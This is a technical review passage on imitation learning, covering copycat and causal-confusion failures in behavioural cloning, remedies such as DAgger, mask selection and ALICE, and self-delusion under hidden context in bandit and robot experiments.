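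The experiments covered five tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and Pong, Enduro and UpNDown are Atari games. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. For every task, the researchers trained two policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations.

- One policy could see the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, this was an extra number in the input, and in the Atari games it was a symbol printed on the screen. Nothing told the policy what the number or symbol meant.
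- The other policy could not. In MountainCar and Hopper it received random noise in place of the extra number, which kept the input the same size, and in the games it received the ordinary screen.

The policies that weren't given the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. The policies that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did, even though both kinds predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had a lower held-out loss than the one without it but earned less reward.

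MountainCar shows why an imitation policy can easily come to rely on the previous action. De Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gives about the expert's next action, in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The two variables that determine the expert's action carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. The previous action, which is not a cause, carried 0.654 bits, more than the first of those variables.

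This is much stronger evidence than the driving reports, because the two policies in each pair differ in only one respect and the harm appears in all five tasks. It also shows that the form of the history matters. In the Atari games, both policies received two successive frames, so even the better one had a little history. The other did worse because it also received a printed record of the last action, which was very easy to read.

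The controlled experiments in MountainCar and Hopper added information that was useless by design. The policy could already observe what the expert acted on, so the previous action could only distract it. But in driving, past observations may also help, for example by revealing that a cyclist is hidden behind a van. The experiments therefore show that access to past actions can do serious harm, but not whether history does more harm than good when it also contains useful information.

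### How predictable a clone's actions are

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in policies that received real past observations and no planted clue. They used six bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo: an ant, a half-cheetah, a hopper, a humanoid, a two-legged walker, and a reaching arm. The experts received the full state, but the clones received only the joint positions at the current and previous steps, so they had to work out velocities from the difference.

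If a clone copies, its next action should be easier to guess from its earlier ones than the expert's is. To measure this, the researchers trained a small network to predict an action from the nine actions before it. They did so once on the expert's runs and once on the clone's own rollouts, and tested each network on runs it had not seen. The *action predictability ratio* is the error for the expert divided by the error for the clone, so a value above 1 suggests copying. (The paper plots its logarithm.)

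The clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's in all six tasks. For the hopper, the mean squared prediction error was 0.00860 for the expert and 0.00107 for the clone, a ratio of 8.0. The ratio was 3.3 for the half-cheetah, 4.6 for the reaching arm, 5.4 for the walker and about 38 for the humanoid. Some failures were also visible in how the clones moved. One walker kept its right knee straight when it needed to bend it, and fell over. Some half-cheetahs never moved, like the car at the traffic light.

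The researchers then compared the ratio with the fraction of the expert's reward that each clone earned. Clones with more predictable actions tended to do worse. The half-cheetah clone earned 61% of its expert's reward, and the humanoid clone earned 11%.

### What the diagnostic cannot show

A high ratio does not show that copying caused the low reward. A robot that has fallen over or got stuck for some other reason may repeat the same action because its observations have stopped changing, in which case the failure caused the repetition. Averaging can also raise the ratio. If an expert's actions vary randomly, a clone trained with squared error learns their average, so its actions will be smoother than the expert's even if it does not use past observations.

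The comparison across tasks has only six data points, and the tasks differ in much more than the amount of copying. The humanoid, for example, is very hard to imitate. Even with 500,000 expert labels, DAgger reached a reward of only 812 on it, while the expert's was 4,963. Copying is unlikely to account for all of that gap.

There is also no ratio for clones that received a single observation, so we don't know how much of the predictability comes from having history. In most of these tasks, history helped. The table shows the average reward over five trained networks. For the reaching arm, rewards are negative, and closer to zero is better.

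| Task | One observation | Two observations, stacked | Recurrent network | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | −311 | 2348 |
| Half-cheetah | −38 | 820 | 830 | 1336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 315 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 367 | 4963 |
| Reaching arm | −79 | −64 | −75 | −10 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 190 | 2428 |

Stacking two observations beat using a single one in five of the six tasks and did worse on the humanoid, but the differences for the hopper and the humanoid are well within the variation between networks. The recurrent network did worse than a policy with no history on the ant, the humanoid and the walker. Copying could explain this, but recurrent networks can also be harder to train, and the researchers did not report the ratio for them separately.

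Wen and colleagues conclude that a policy can benefit from history and still copy its previous action too much, doing better than a memoryless policy but worse than it could. The best support is an intervention in which they trained the clones to discard information about the previous action that did not help predict the next one. The actions became less predictable and the reward went up in all six tasks. This makes it more plausible that copying was lowering the original clones' reward, although the training also changes other things about the policy.

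### When the car already knows its speed

The 2021 paper returned to CARLA for the comparison, using dense traffic and the recordings that Codevilla and colleagues had made. One policy received the current image, and another also received the previous six. Wen and colleagues trained three networks of each kind and tested each one three times on 100 runs. The recordings already included noise in the expert's driving and images from extra cameras, both of which reduce distribution shift. The networks also learned to predict the car's speed from the image, a task that Codevilla and colleagues had introduced to reduce inertia.

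| Success rate | Current image only | With past images |
|---|---|---|
| Speed given | 42.7% ± 8.7 | 33.0% ± 4.2 |
| Speed withheld | 9.2% ± 2.4 | 25.7% ± 1.0 |

Past images lowered the success rate by almost ten points when the policies also received the car's speed, but nearly tripled it when they did not. The recordings come mostly from light traffic, where the researchers suggest that past images may mainly add information about the car's own speed. A policy that already has the speed would gain little from past images except another way to copy. The drop is less certain than the gain because results varied a good deal among the networks given a single image.

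They also found that, on held-out driving with the speed given, the policy with past images predicted the expert's actions better than the single-image policy on ordinary frames, but worse at changepoints, such as when a driver brakes for a red light. This matches the pattern in the traffic-light example, even though nobody had designed this network to copy.

In the same experiment, the action predictability ratio was higher in the setting where history helped the policy most. Dividing the paper's error for the expert by its error for the policy with past images gives 1.7 with the speed and 2.2 without it. By this measure, the policy copied more without the speed, so a higher ratio does not always mean that history did more harm.

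## Does the policy learn the wrong causes, or does it meet inputs it was not trained on?

De Haan and colleagues argue that a network that brakes only when the dashboard brake light is on has mistaken an effect of braking for its cause. They would find out which inputs the driver responds to and remove the rest. Spencer and colleagues replied that the same failure is ordinary distribution shift. The recordings rarely show a pedestrian ahead while the light is off, and a policy that fails to brake keeps the light off. They would keep all the inputs and give more weight to the situations that the policy's own actions lead to.

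### Seeing the light and switching it on

Suppose a driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian is in view, and a dashboard light shows whether the brake was on at the previous step. In 1,000 recorded steps, pedestrians appear ten times, for 20 steps each.

| In view | Brake light | Decisions | Driver's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Off | 790 | Drive on |
| Nobody | On | 10 | Drive on |
| Pedestrian | Off | 10 | Brake |
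| Pedestrian | On | 190 | Brake |

The light is on in 200 decisions, and the driver brakes in 190 of them, or 95%. Now suppose a mechanic rewires the light so that it comes on at random. The driver ignores the light, and pedestrians are in view 20% of the time, so the driver brakes at only 20% of the moments when it is on. In symbols,

p(brake | light on) = 0.95

p(brake | do(light on)) = 0.20

The *do* operator represents setting a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between observing a variable and setting it with a lawn sprinkler. A farmer who notices that the sprinkler is on learns something about the season, and so about how much rain has fallen, but a farmer who switches it on learns nothing about the season from doing so.

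A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which can make them correlate even if neither influences the other. In De Haan and colleagues' causal graph, the confounder is Zₜ = [Xₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁], the list of inputs X and the action A from the previous step. Zₜ influences every input in Xₜ, and some of those inputs influence Aₜ. In the example, braking a moment ago turned the light on, and a pedestrian who was in view a moment ago is probably still there. The light therefore correlates with the driver's next action without influencing it. In a rollout, the policy's own actions replace the driver's in Zₜ, so the correlation can disappear.

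They treat any such change in the inputs as an intervention, so the policy should model p(A | do(X)). They also prove that a policy can match the expert's p(A | do(X)) for every X only if its graph has the same arrows as the expert's. The proof assumes *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it.

Recordings alone may not reveal the causal graph. A standard test checks whether an input gives any information about the action beyond what Zₜ gives. In the MountainCar task, de Haan and colleagues measured 0.013 and 0.019 bits for the two real causes and 0.027 bits for the previous action. The previous action is part of Zₜ, so the true figure for it is zero and the 0.027 is estimation error. The real causes score no higher because the car's position and speed follow exactly from the previous step. The test therefore identifies no input as a cause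 of the expert's action, which is why de Haan and colleagues turned to experiments.

### One network for every choice of inputs

Their method has four steps.

1. Split the observation into n separate variables. For the Atari games, they trained a network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, ideally with each number describing one aspect of the scene.
2. Train one policy network with random inputs switched off. For each example, draw a mask G of n zeros and ones, multiply the inputs by it, and give the network both the result and the mask. The network learns f([X ⊙ G, G]), where ⊙ multiplies element by element. It thus contains 2ⁿ policies, one for every choice of inputs.
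3. Score some of the masks. One way is to run the policy with a given mask for an episode and record its total reward. The other is to collect states from rollouts, pick those on which the masked policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. Masks that agree better with the expert score higher.
4. Fit the scores with one weight per variable, use the weights to choose more promising masks, and repeat. At the end, keep the variables with positive weights.

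Thirty variables allow more than a billion masks, but the last step estimates only 30 weights and a constant. This relies on the assumption that each variable adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever else the policy receives. The assumption could fail if two variables help only when the policy receives both.

Scoring by reward worked best. After tens of episodes on MountainCar and the one-legged Hopper robot, the method performed nearly as well as a policy that never received the previous action, and it selected the correct variables. GAIL, which trains a policy by trial and error until a second network cannot distinguish its runs from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper.

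Using expert queries to choose a mask closed only part of the gap on these two tasks, but it took far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. De Haan and colleagues also tested dropout, which Bansal and colleagues had used on the car's past positions. For this test, they trained the same network with inputs masked at random, then ran it with every input switched on. This helped on both tasks, but less than choosing a mask did.

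On the Atari games, scoring by reward matched the policy trained without the printed action on Pong and UpNDown. On Enduro, it did better than the misled policy. Dropout helped only on UpNDown. Expert queries failed on all the games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert does not always lead to high reward. Compressing the frames also lowered reward somewhat, even without a printed action.

The method depends on first separating the variables. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs together with a fixed rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with 30 test episodes and from −140 to −165 with 20 expert queries. This matters for camera images, because their pixels are not already separated into causes and nuisance variables.

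Reward is also information that ordinary imitation does not have. A search by reward finds the inputs that work best, whether or not the expert uses them, so its success does not by itself confirm the causal explanation. That explanation has some direct support from Pong, where randomly changing the variables that the method had labelled as nuisances changed the printed digit but did not move the ball or paddles.

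### The objection that nothing is confounded

Spencer and colleagues argue that these experiments contain no true confounding, because the data include every relevant variable. The table shows why. The gap between 95% and 20% appears only if we look at the light alone. If we also know that a pedestrian is in view, the driver brakes every time, whether the light came on by itself or a mechanic switched it on. More generally,

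p(A | do(X)) = p(A | X)

for every X that occurs in the data, provided that X contains everything the expert responds to. The previous step can affect the action only through X, and the policy receives all of X. With unlimited data that cover every combination of inputs, and a network able to represent the expert, behavioural cloning finds the right policy without any causal reasoning.

They attribute the failure to limited data, a restricted policy class, or both. In the example, "brake when the light is on" is wrong in 20 of the 1,000 decisions, while "brake when a pedestrian is in view" is never wrong. Only those 20 decisions distinguish the two rules, so a network trained on a short recording might easily fail to learn the better one.

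Feedback then increases the error. A policy that follows the light never starts to brake, so if pedestrians are still in view 20% of the time, its error rate rises from 2% on the recordings to 20% in its own rollouts.

### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into regimes by whether the policy class contains the expert's policy and whether the expert's data cover the states the learner will visit. Coverage means that C, the ratio in the earlier bound TCuε, is finite. The table gives the bound on the extra cost for each regime, with values for the earlier example of T = 100, ε = 0.001, C = 5 and u = 1. Their analysis assumes unlimited data.

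| Regime | Can the policy represent the expert? | Do the data cover the learner's states? | Plain cloning | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not needed | Error goes to 0 | More data and a broad enough policy class |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes | min(TCuε, T²ε) = 0.5 | uTε = 0.1, with a simulator or an expert on call |
| Hard | No | No | T²ε = 10 | uTε = 0.1, only with an expert on call |

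Spencer and colleagues, who coined these names, suspect that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice. Human drivers make small mistakes and recover from them, so a large set of recordings may contain most of the situations a policy gets into. They offer this as speculation and do not estimate C for a real driving dataset.

### ALICE, a remedy that needs a simulator

ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) is their method for the Goldilocks regime. It uses the existing demonstrations and a simulator, but asks the expert for nothing more. In its simplest form, it weights each recorded example by

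r(s) = ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)

where ρ is how often each of them visits the state s.

We can work out these weights by hand for the policy that follows the brake light. The light is always off in its rollouts, and a pedestrian is in view 20% of the time. In the recordings, a pedestrian appears with the light off in only 1% of decisions, so those ten examples get a weight of 20. The examples with the light on get a weight of zero. The policy's error on the reweighted data is 20%, the same as in its rollouts, so training now strongly favors the rule based on pedestrians.

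Once the policy changes, so do the states it visits, and the weights are out of date. ALICE therefore runs the new policy in the simulator, computes new weights, adds the resulting losses to the earlier ones, and retrains. The guarantee for this form is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tu(ε + γ)

where γ is the error in estimating the ratio r. Here ε is the error on the *reweighted* data, which may be higher than the error on the original recordings. Estimating r is also hard when a state is a camera image. Spencer and colleagues suggest raising the estimate to a power between 0 and 1, which keeps extreme weights under control.

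A second form, adapted from an earlier algorithm called FAIL, compares the states that actions lead to instead of the actions themselves. Training uses a second function to find the largest difference between the states the learner reaches next and those the expert reached, then shrinks that difference. This form does not need the ratio r, but the learner must be able to get back to the expert's distribution of states in one step. If recovery takes k steps, the bound can return to T²ε, while DAgger still achieves kTε. A third form combines the first two.

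The paper reports no experimental results for ALICE. Spencer and colleagues ran plain cloning on standard benchmarks and found that it already did about as well as the expert on most of them, which left ALICE nothing to improve. They conclude that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and call for harder ones. That is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but ALICE remains a theoretical proposal, with no evidence that it stops copying in a policy that copies.

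### What more data can fix

Spencer and colleagues also trained clones that received the previous action, so their tests bear on the other half of the dispute. If that input were harmful in itself, these clones should have done much worse than the clones without it. The table shows the average reward after training on 25 demonstrations.

| Task | Expert | Clone without previous action | Clone with previous action |
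|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
| Half-cheetah | 4515 ± 111 | 4388 ± 495 | 4338 ± 792 |
| Ant | 4186 ± 1081 | 3353 ± 1801 | 2919 ± 1968 |
| Walker | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 | 4451 ± 1491 |

The two clones were also nearly equal on three more tasks (CartPole, Acrobot and a reaching arm). MountainCar is the most informative case, because de Haan and colleagues had found clear harm there. Spencer and colleagues attribute the difference between the two findings to better optimisation and different network architectures. The averages for the ant and the walker did fall, but by less than the spread in the results.

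However, MountainCar is the only one of de Haan and colleagues' five tasks in this comparison. Hopper has a result only without the previous action, and the Atari games have none. In those games, a network has to find the ball and paddles in an image but can simply read the last action off the screen, which makes it especially likely to learn the shortcut. So the retest weakens the claim that adding the previous action generally ruins a policy, but it doesn't explain away the Atari results.

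De Haan and colleagues' learning curves don't settle the question either. The policies that eventually caught up fit the finite-data explanation, but those that never did may have needed still more data or a network able to represent the expert. The experiments mainly showed that more inputs can make imitation worse. More demonstrations usually helped, although Kaddour and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that more data can make imitation worse.

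More data of the same kind should not help in two cases. The first is when the network is restricted. Suppose it misreads one image in 33 at random, either detecting a pedestrian who isn't there or missing one who is. In the example, when the light is off and the network detects a pedestrian, it is wrong about 71% of the time, because 790 of the decisions with the light off have nobody in view and only ten have a pedestrian. The best prediction is therefore to drive on, so even with unlimited recordings, the policy with the lowest error rate (about 1.6%) never starts to brake if it always takes its most probable action. A policy that brakes exactly when the network detects a pedestrian has an error rate of 3% on the recordings but drives far better.

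Whether this is a confounding problem depends on what causes the misreadings. If a larger network would read the images correctly, the policy class is too small, as Spencer and colleagues propose. If fog on the camera hides the pedestrian from any network, the driver has information that the policy lacks, which makes it a true hidden confounder. Spencer and colleagues agree that cloning can then fail even with unlimited data. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that imitation can become impossible if hidden confounders differ in distribution between the recordings and deployment, although the recordings remain useful if the learner also receives a reward.

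In the other case, two inputs always match in the recordings. In the table, the light lags the brake by one step, so every stop includes an image of a pedestrian with the light off. De Haan and colleagues describe a light that comes on immediately. If the recorder pairs each action with an image taken just after it, every braking image shows the light on, and a policy that follows the light makes no errors on the recordings. The recordings then leave p(A | do(X)) undetermined for a pedestrian with the light off, the combination that matters, and more recordings of the same kind would not help.

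In a similar robotics example from *CIVIL* (2025), a cup always stands next to a bowl during training. A robot can find the cup by looking at either object, and in a linear model infinitely many sets of weights fit the data equally well. This ambiguity does no harm until somebody moves the bowl. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) describes how Lee and colleagues address such perfect correlations. They train a varied set of policies, then use validation data to choose among them. Like the masks, the validation data provides new evidence to resolve ambiguity in the demonstrations.

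### Is the dispute about words or about remedies?

The disagreement is partly about words. Both groups agree that the policy relies on an input that predicts the expert's actions well, and that this input stops being reliable once the policy is in control. De Haan and colleagues call causal misidentification an effect of distribution shift. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) puts both papers in the same group, noting that neither involves an explicit hidden confounder but that the correlation with past actions can be written as if a hidden variable produced it. Kaddour and colleagues likewise distinguish causal confusion, in which the policy observes everything the expert used, from unobserved confounding.

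Spencer and colleagues have the better argument about what caused the failure in the 2019 experiments. DAgger fixed it with enough labels, and GAIL was no worse on Hopper when it received the previous action. Both methods train on the policy's own rollouts, and neither tries to find causes. The causal account also cannot explain every failure under distribution shift. For example, the kart in the racing game fell off the track even though there was no nuisance variable.

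The remedies differ, though. Removing an input works even if two inputs never disagree in the recordings, because a policy without the light as an input has to rely on the road. Reweighting fails in that case because the recordings contain no example of a pedestrian with the light off to weight more heavily. But removing an input also discards any useful information it carries. Spencer and colleagues point out that policies often need their past actions to behave smoothly, and past images may show both a cyclist's speed and the policy's last action. Reweighting lets the policy keep using such inputs where they help.

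They also need different resources. Choosing a mask requires either an expert who can answer queries or a measure of reward, and ALICE requires a good simulator. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to find nuisance variables without further expert queries or reward measurements. The method randomizes the starting states of the demonstrations. If an input influences the expert, some part of the starting state should correlate with both that input and an action soon afterwards. If no part does, the method removes the input. Under the paper's assumptions, this never removes a real cause, though it may leave some nuisance variables in. The method was tested on two simple control tasks, CartPole and a reaching arm.

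A more recent experiment suggests that choosing the right inputs and coping with distribution shift are separate problems. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, built simulated mazes in which a hidden wind affects both a robot's movement and its compass. The expert knows which way it is facing, but the imitator has only the compass. In the recordings of the expert, the compass correlates with the expert's turns, but the wind changes when the imitator takes over. Methods that used every input almost never reached the goal.

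Removing the compass was not enough on long routes. When the researchers supplied a causal graph to identify the right inputs, cloning achieved 88.9% of the expert's success rate for an ant-like robot in a medium maze, where successful runs take about 300 steps. In a larger maze, with runs of about 700 steps, this fell to 71.2%, and the robot drifted off the expert's path into places the demonstrations did not cover. For a humanoid robot on runs of more than 1,000 steps, it fell to 30.8%, though the change of body probably accounts for some of that drop. Two methods that combined the right inputs with practice in the maze averaged 90% of the expert's success rate. Because of the hidden wind, we can't tell from these results who was right about the 2019 experiments, but they do show that a policy can use the right inputs and still fail as its errors build up.

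## What happens when the policy reads its own past actions as the expert's?

Suppose a delivery company tells each driver at the start of a shift how fast to drive, and nobody records the instruction. The target speed is *hidden context*, information that the expert uses but the learner cannot observe directly. In the brake-light example, the policy received everything the driver responded to, so unlimited and varied data could have fixed it. Here the policy isn't given the target speed and can only infer it from the past.

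In the recordings, past actions are good evidence of the target speed. A driver who accelerates at 50 km/h probably has a target above 50. In a rollout, though, the policy chose the past actions itself. If it accelerated at 50 km/h on a guess, that acceleration is no evidence of the target. A policy trained only on recordings still treats the acceleration as the choice of a driver who knew the target, so it accelerates again.

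### Two posteriors for one history

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains the error with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model that imitates the expert without this information opens each box with probability 1/2. Because every recorded choice led to the prize, the model predicts the prize with certainty once it has picked a box, even though the correct probability is still 1/2.

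They call this *self-delusion* and credit earlier papers with pointing it out. They solve it with the *do* operator, which treats an action that the model chose without knowing the context as an intervention. The action then carries no information about the context, but what happens afterwards does, since finding the frog shows where the prize is.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, apply the argument to imitation over long runs. Each run has a context c that stays fixed until the end. The expert acts on the state and the context, π*(a | s, c), and the learner has only the history hₜ = (s₁, a₁, …, sₜ). A *posterior* is the probability of each context given the evidence so far. There are two ways to compute it:

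p_off(c | hₜ) ∝ p(c) · Πᵢ π*(aᵢ | sᵢ, c) · P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

p_on(c | hₜ) ∝ p(c) · Πᵢ P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

The products run over the past steps, and ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. The off-policy posterior includes the probability that the expert would have taken each past action in context c. This is correct for recordings, where the expert did choose the actions. The on-policy posterior leaves that factor out, which is correct in a rollout. In both cases the learner then averages the expert's behaviour over the contexts:

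π(a | hₜ) = Σ_c p(c | hₜ) · π*(a | sₜ, c)

With p_off, this average is the best possible prediction of the expert's next action from the history, so behavioural cloning learns it when given unlimited recordings and a flexible enough network. The policy can therefore have the lowest achievable held-out error and still act on a false conclusion. Ortega and colleagues stress that neither a more expressive model nor more data removes the bias.

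### A slot machine with five arms

Ortega and colleagues also devised the test problem that Swamy and colleagues use, a *bandit*, or slot machine with K arms. One arm is correct for the whole run, and only the expert knows which. The expert pulls it with probability 1 − e and otherwise pulls one of the others at random. After each pull, the machine gives a positive response for the correct arm and a negative one for any other, but it flips the response with probability f.

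Let K = 5, e = 0.1 and f = 0.4. The learner starts with a probability of 0.2 for each arm, pulls arm 3 at random, and gets a negative response.

| | If arm 3 is correct | If a particular other arm is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a negative response | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Probability that the expert pulls arm 3 | 0.9 | 0.025 |
| Product of the two | 0.36 | 0.015 |

The on-policy learner uses only the first row, and its probability for arm 3 falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 4 × 0.6) = 0.143. The off-policy learner uses the product, and its probability rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.015) = 0.857. Despite the evidence it has just received against arm 3, the off-policy learner pulls that arm again with probability 0.775, compared with 0.15 for the on-policy learner.

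The learner may never correct the mistake, even after many more negative responses. A short calculation, which is in neither paper, shows when this happens. Suppose the learner keeps pulling the same wrong arm, and consider the odds it assigns to that arm against the correct one.

- Treating the pull as the expert's multiplies the odds by (1 − e)(K − 1)/e each time, which is 36 in the example.
- A positive response multiplies the odds by (1 − f)/f, and a negative one divides them by the same number.
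- Because the arm is wrong, positive responses come with probability f and negative ones with probability 1 − f.

Taking logarithms turns these factors into sums. On average, repeating the wrong arm strengthens the learner's belief in it if

ln[(1 − e)(K − 1)/e] > (1 − 2f) · ln[(1 − f)/f]

In the example, the left side is 3.58 and the right side is 0.08, so the belief grows quickly. If the machine is much more reliable, with f = 0.05, the right side rises to 2.65 and the belief still grows. Even a negative response, which the machine then gives for 95% of wrong pulls, leaves the odds about 1.9 times (36/19) as high as before. With e = 0.1, repetition weakens the belief only if the flip rate is below about 2.3%.

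If the expert makes more mistakes, with e = 0.3 and f = 0.05, the left side is only 2.23 and the inequality fails. Such an expert is safer to copy in this respect, because each action is weaker evidence of what the expert knew. The inequality applies only to a learner that repeats one arm, and a few pulls of other arms can change the outcome of a particular run.

Swamy and colleagues simulated both learners with five arms for many values of e and f, and checked whether they matched the expert after 2,000 pulls. The on-policy learner did at every setting except f = 0.5, where the responses contain no information. The off-policy learner matched the expert for some values but failed for nearby ones. In a failing case, it chose its first arm at random and kept pulling it, so it was right in about one run in five. It succeeded over a wider range of flip rates when the expert made more errors,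 as the inequality suggests. The simulation computed both learners exactly, using the correct e and f, so poor network training cannot explain the difference.

Ortega and colleagues had published a smaller demonstration, with e = 0.4, f = 0.25 and three runs of 20 pulls for each kind of learner. The learner that treated its own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs. The learner that treated its pulls as interventions was mostly pulling the right arm by the end of all three of its runs.

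### Why more recordings do not supply the missing posterior

Training a network to use p_on is difficult because the recordings omit the context. If the network's first action differs from the expert's, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. We could switch to another recording that begins with the network's action, but that expert may have been acting in a different context. Ortega and colleagues point out that this problem remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of actions and observations. Learning from recordings alone therefore requires assumptions about what the hidden variable is, and they left open how to build these assumptions into training.

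The solution is straightforward if an expert is available during training. The network acts, the environment responds, and an expert who knows the context names the action they would have taken. Training then raises the probability of the expert's action, while the history still contains the network's own action. Ortega and colleagues call this *counterfactual teaching*. It closely resembles DAgger with a history-conditioned policy, although DAgger was meant to reduce distribution shift.

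### What the theorems guarantee

Swamy and colleagues compare the average reward per step of the expert and the learner as the run becomes infinitely long. They give an upper bound on this gap for each kind of method:

- For methods like DAgger, it is the error that remains in the long run on the learner's own histories, multiplied by a constant H, the most that one mistake can cost (u in the earlier bounds).
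- For methods like GAIL, which match the expert's reward in rollouts, it is the mismatch that remains in the long run.
- For behavioural cloning, it is the *sum* of the errors at all time steps, measured on the expert's histories.

The first two bounds don't count early mistakes as long as the learner eventually stops making them. This suits hidden context well, because no learner can identify the right arm before the first pull. The sum in the bound for cloning always includes early errors.

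The guarantee that an on-policy learner eventually matches the expert depends on strong assumptions. A long enough history must reveal what matters about the context, whichever policy is acting. The policy class must contain a policy whose errors shrink to zero as the history grows. For DAgger, mistakes must also be recoverable, so that H is finite. The bandit meets these conditions if the learner sometimes pulls an arm at random, which the proof requires and the simulation included. The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A car might need a hundred steps to infer the right speed, and the theorem doesn't limit the damage done in that time.

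Swamy and colleagues then prove that cloning can fail even if its error shrinks to zero. Their example is a walk along a cliff, where the learner steps off with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. The probability that it is still on the path after t steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1)

It therefore eventually falls and gets no reward after that. However, this example has no hidden context, only a mistake that cannot be recovered from, and DAgger's bound does not protect against such mistakes either. The bandit example is better evidence that hidden context makes cloned policies repeat their own actions.

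They conclude that a learner must interact with the environment to prevent latching. That is too strong as a general rule, because the off-policy learner succeeds in their own bandit problem for many values of e and f. The results do show that learning from recordings alone cannot guarantee success on every problem of this kind.

### Simulated robots with a secret target speed

The experiments used two simulated bodies, a half-cheetah and a four-legged ant, which had to run at a target speed chosen at random for each episode. The expert received the target speed. The half-cheetah's learner received only a signal of whether it was running faster or slower than the target. The ant's learner received no information about the target for the first 200 steps, and then received the target itself.

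Swamy and colleagues trained policies by behavioral cloning and by DAgger, each with and without history. They trained four policies of each kind. The policies with history received the last five states and four actions. Cloning used 25 expert runs of up to 1,000 steps, and DAgger added nine rounds of the learner's own runs, labeled by the expert.

On both bodies, history lowered the average reward of the cloned policies. It caused no sharp drop for DAgger. Given enough time in a run, DAgger policies with history predicted the expert's actions on their own rollouts better than DAgger policies without it. When the ant's target appeared at step 200, errors fell for every method, but much more for DAgger.

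The theory predicts this pattern, but other explanations are possible. The policies with history were recurrent networks and the others were ordinary ones, so the comparison also changed the architecture. Recurrent networks had also done badly in some of Wen and colleagues' tasks. DAgger used as much computation as cloning but far more labelled data, with 180 extra runs for the half-cheetah. For DAgger, history improved prediction error, which need not mean a higher reward.

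### When the expert cannot be imitated at all

On-policy training helps only if the hidden context leaves traces that the learner can observe. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which drone footage of a motorway shows the speeds and positions of cars but not their tail lights, which the drivers behind respond to. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the right action depends on whether the light of the car in front is on, and the footage contains no clue to that. The driver always earns a reward of 1, but a policy that perfectly reproduces the driver's recorded behaviour earns 0.5 on average, and no other policy based on the footage can do better.

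They call an expert's performance *imitable* if we can use the recordings and a causal graph to compute a policy that gets the same distribution of rewards as the expert in every world that fits the graph. They prove that this holds exactly when the policy can observe a set of inputs Z such that, once we know Z, the expert's action is related to the reward only through the action's own effects. The policy should then copy the expert's p(action | Z). For example, if the tail light influenced drivers but didn't affect the reward, it would be enough to choose actions at random, as often as the drivers chose them given Z.

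By this criterion, an extra input can also do harm without any copying or shortage of data. In a second motorway example, the recordings include the braking of a car in the left lane, which brakes because of the tail light ahead or the weather. The weather also affects the reward. Given the speed of the car in front, the expert's speed is independent of the weather. If a clone also uses the left car's braking, its speed depends on the weather, which changes the rewards it gets. In simulation, the distance between the clone's distribution of rewards and the expert's was 0.0018 when the clone used only the speed of the car in front, and 0.2937 when it used both inputs.

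The criterion is strict because it must hold for every world that fits the graph. Zhang and colleagues show that imitation is sometimes possible using the probabilities in the recordings when the graph alone is not enough. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the criterion to runs with several decisions.

These limits don't contradict the success of on-policy learners in the bandit. A policy can infer a target speed from its history if the speed stays fixed for the whole run and affects the observations, but it can't infer the state of a tail light that changes from moment to moment and affects nothing else in the footage.

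*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* considers the reverse case, where the learner sees the context when it acts but the recordings omit it. Suppose medical records show which of two drugs a doctor gave each patient, but not the blood test that the doctor based the choice on. If half the patients tested positive and half received each drug, "drug A for positives" and "drug B for positives" fit the records equally well. If 70% tested positive and 70% received drug A, we could infer that positives got drug A, but only if we knew that the records covered the same mix of patients.

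The paper proves that if this mix is unknown and the context does not affect what happens next, two policies can fit the recordings equally well even though each is the best possible under one reward and the worst possible under another. If instead the reward is the same in every context, any deterministic policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies of states and actions is optimal, provided the recordings include every context the learner will meet. Patients who visibly react to the wrong drug are easier to learn from, because their reactions reveal something about the missing test.

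### Language models that continue from their own errors

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Ortega and colleagues apply their argument to this case, where the hidden context is whatever the human writers of the training text knew or intended. To illustrate the danger, they imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it twice.

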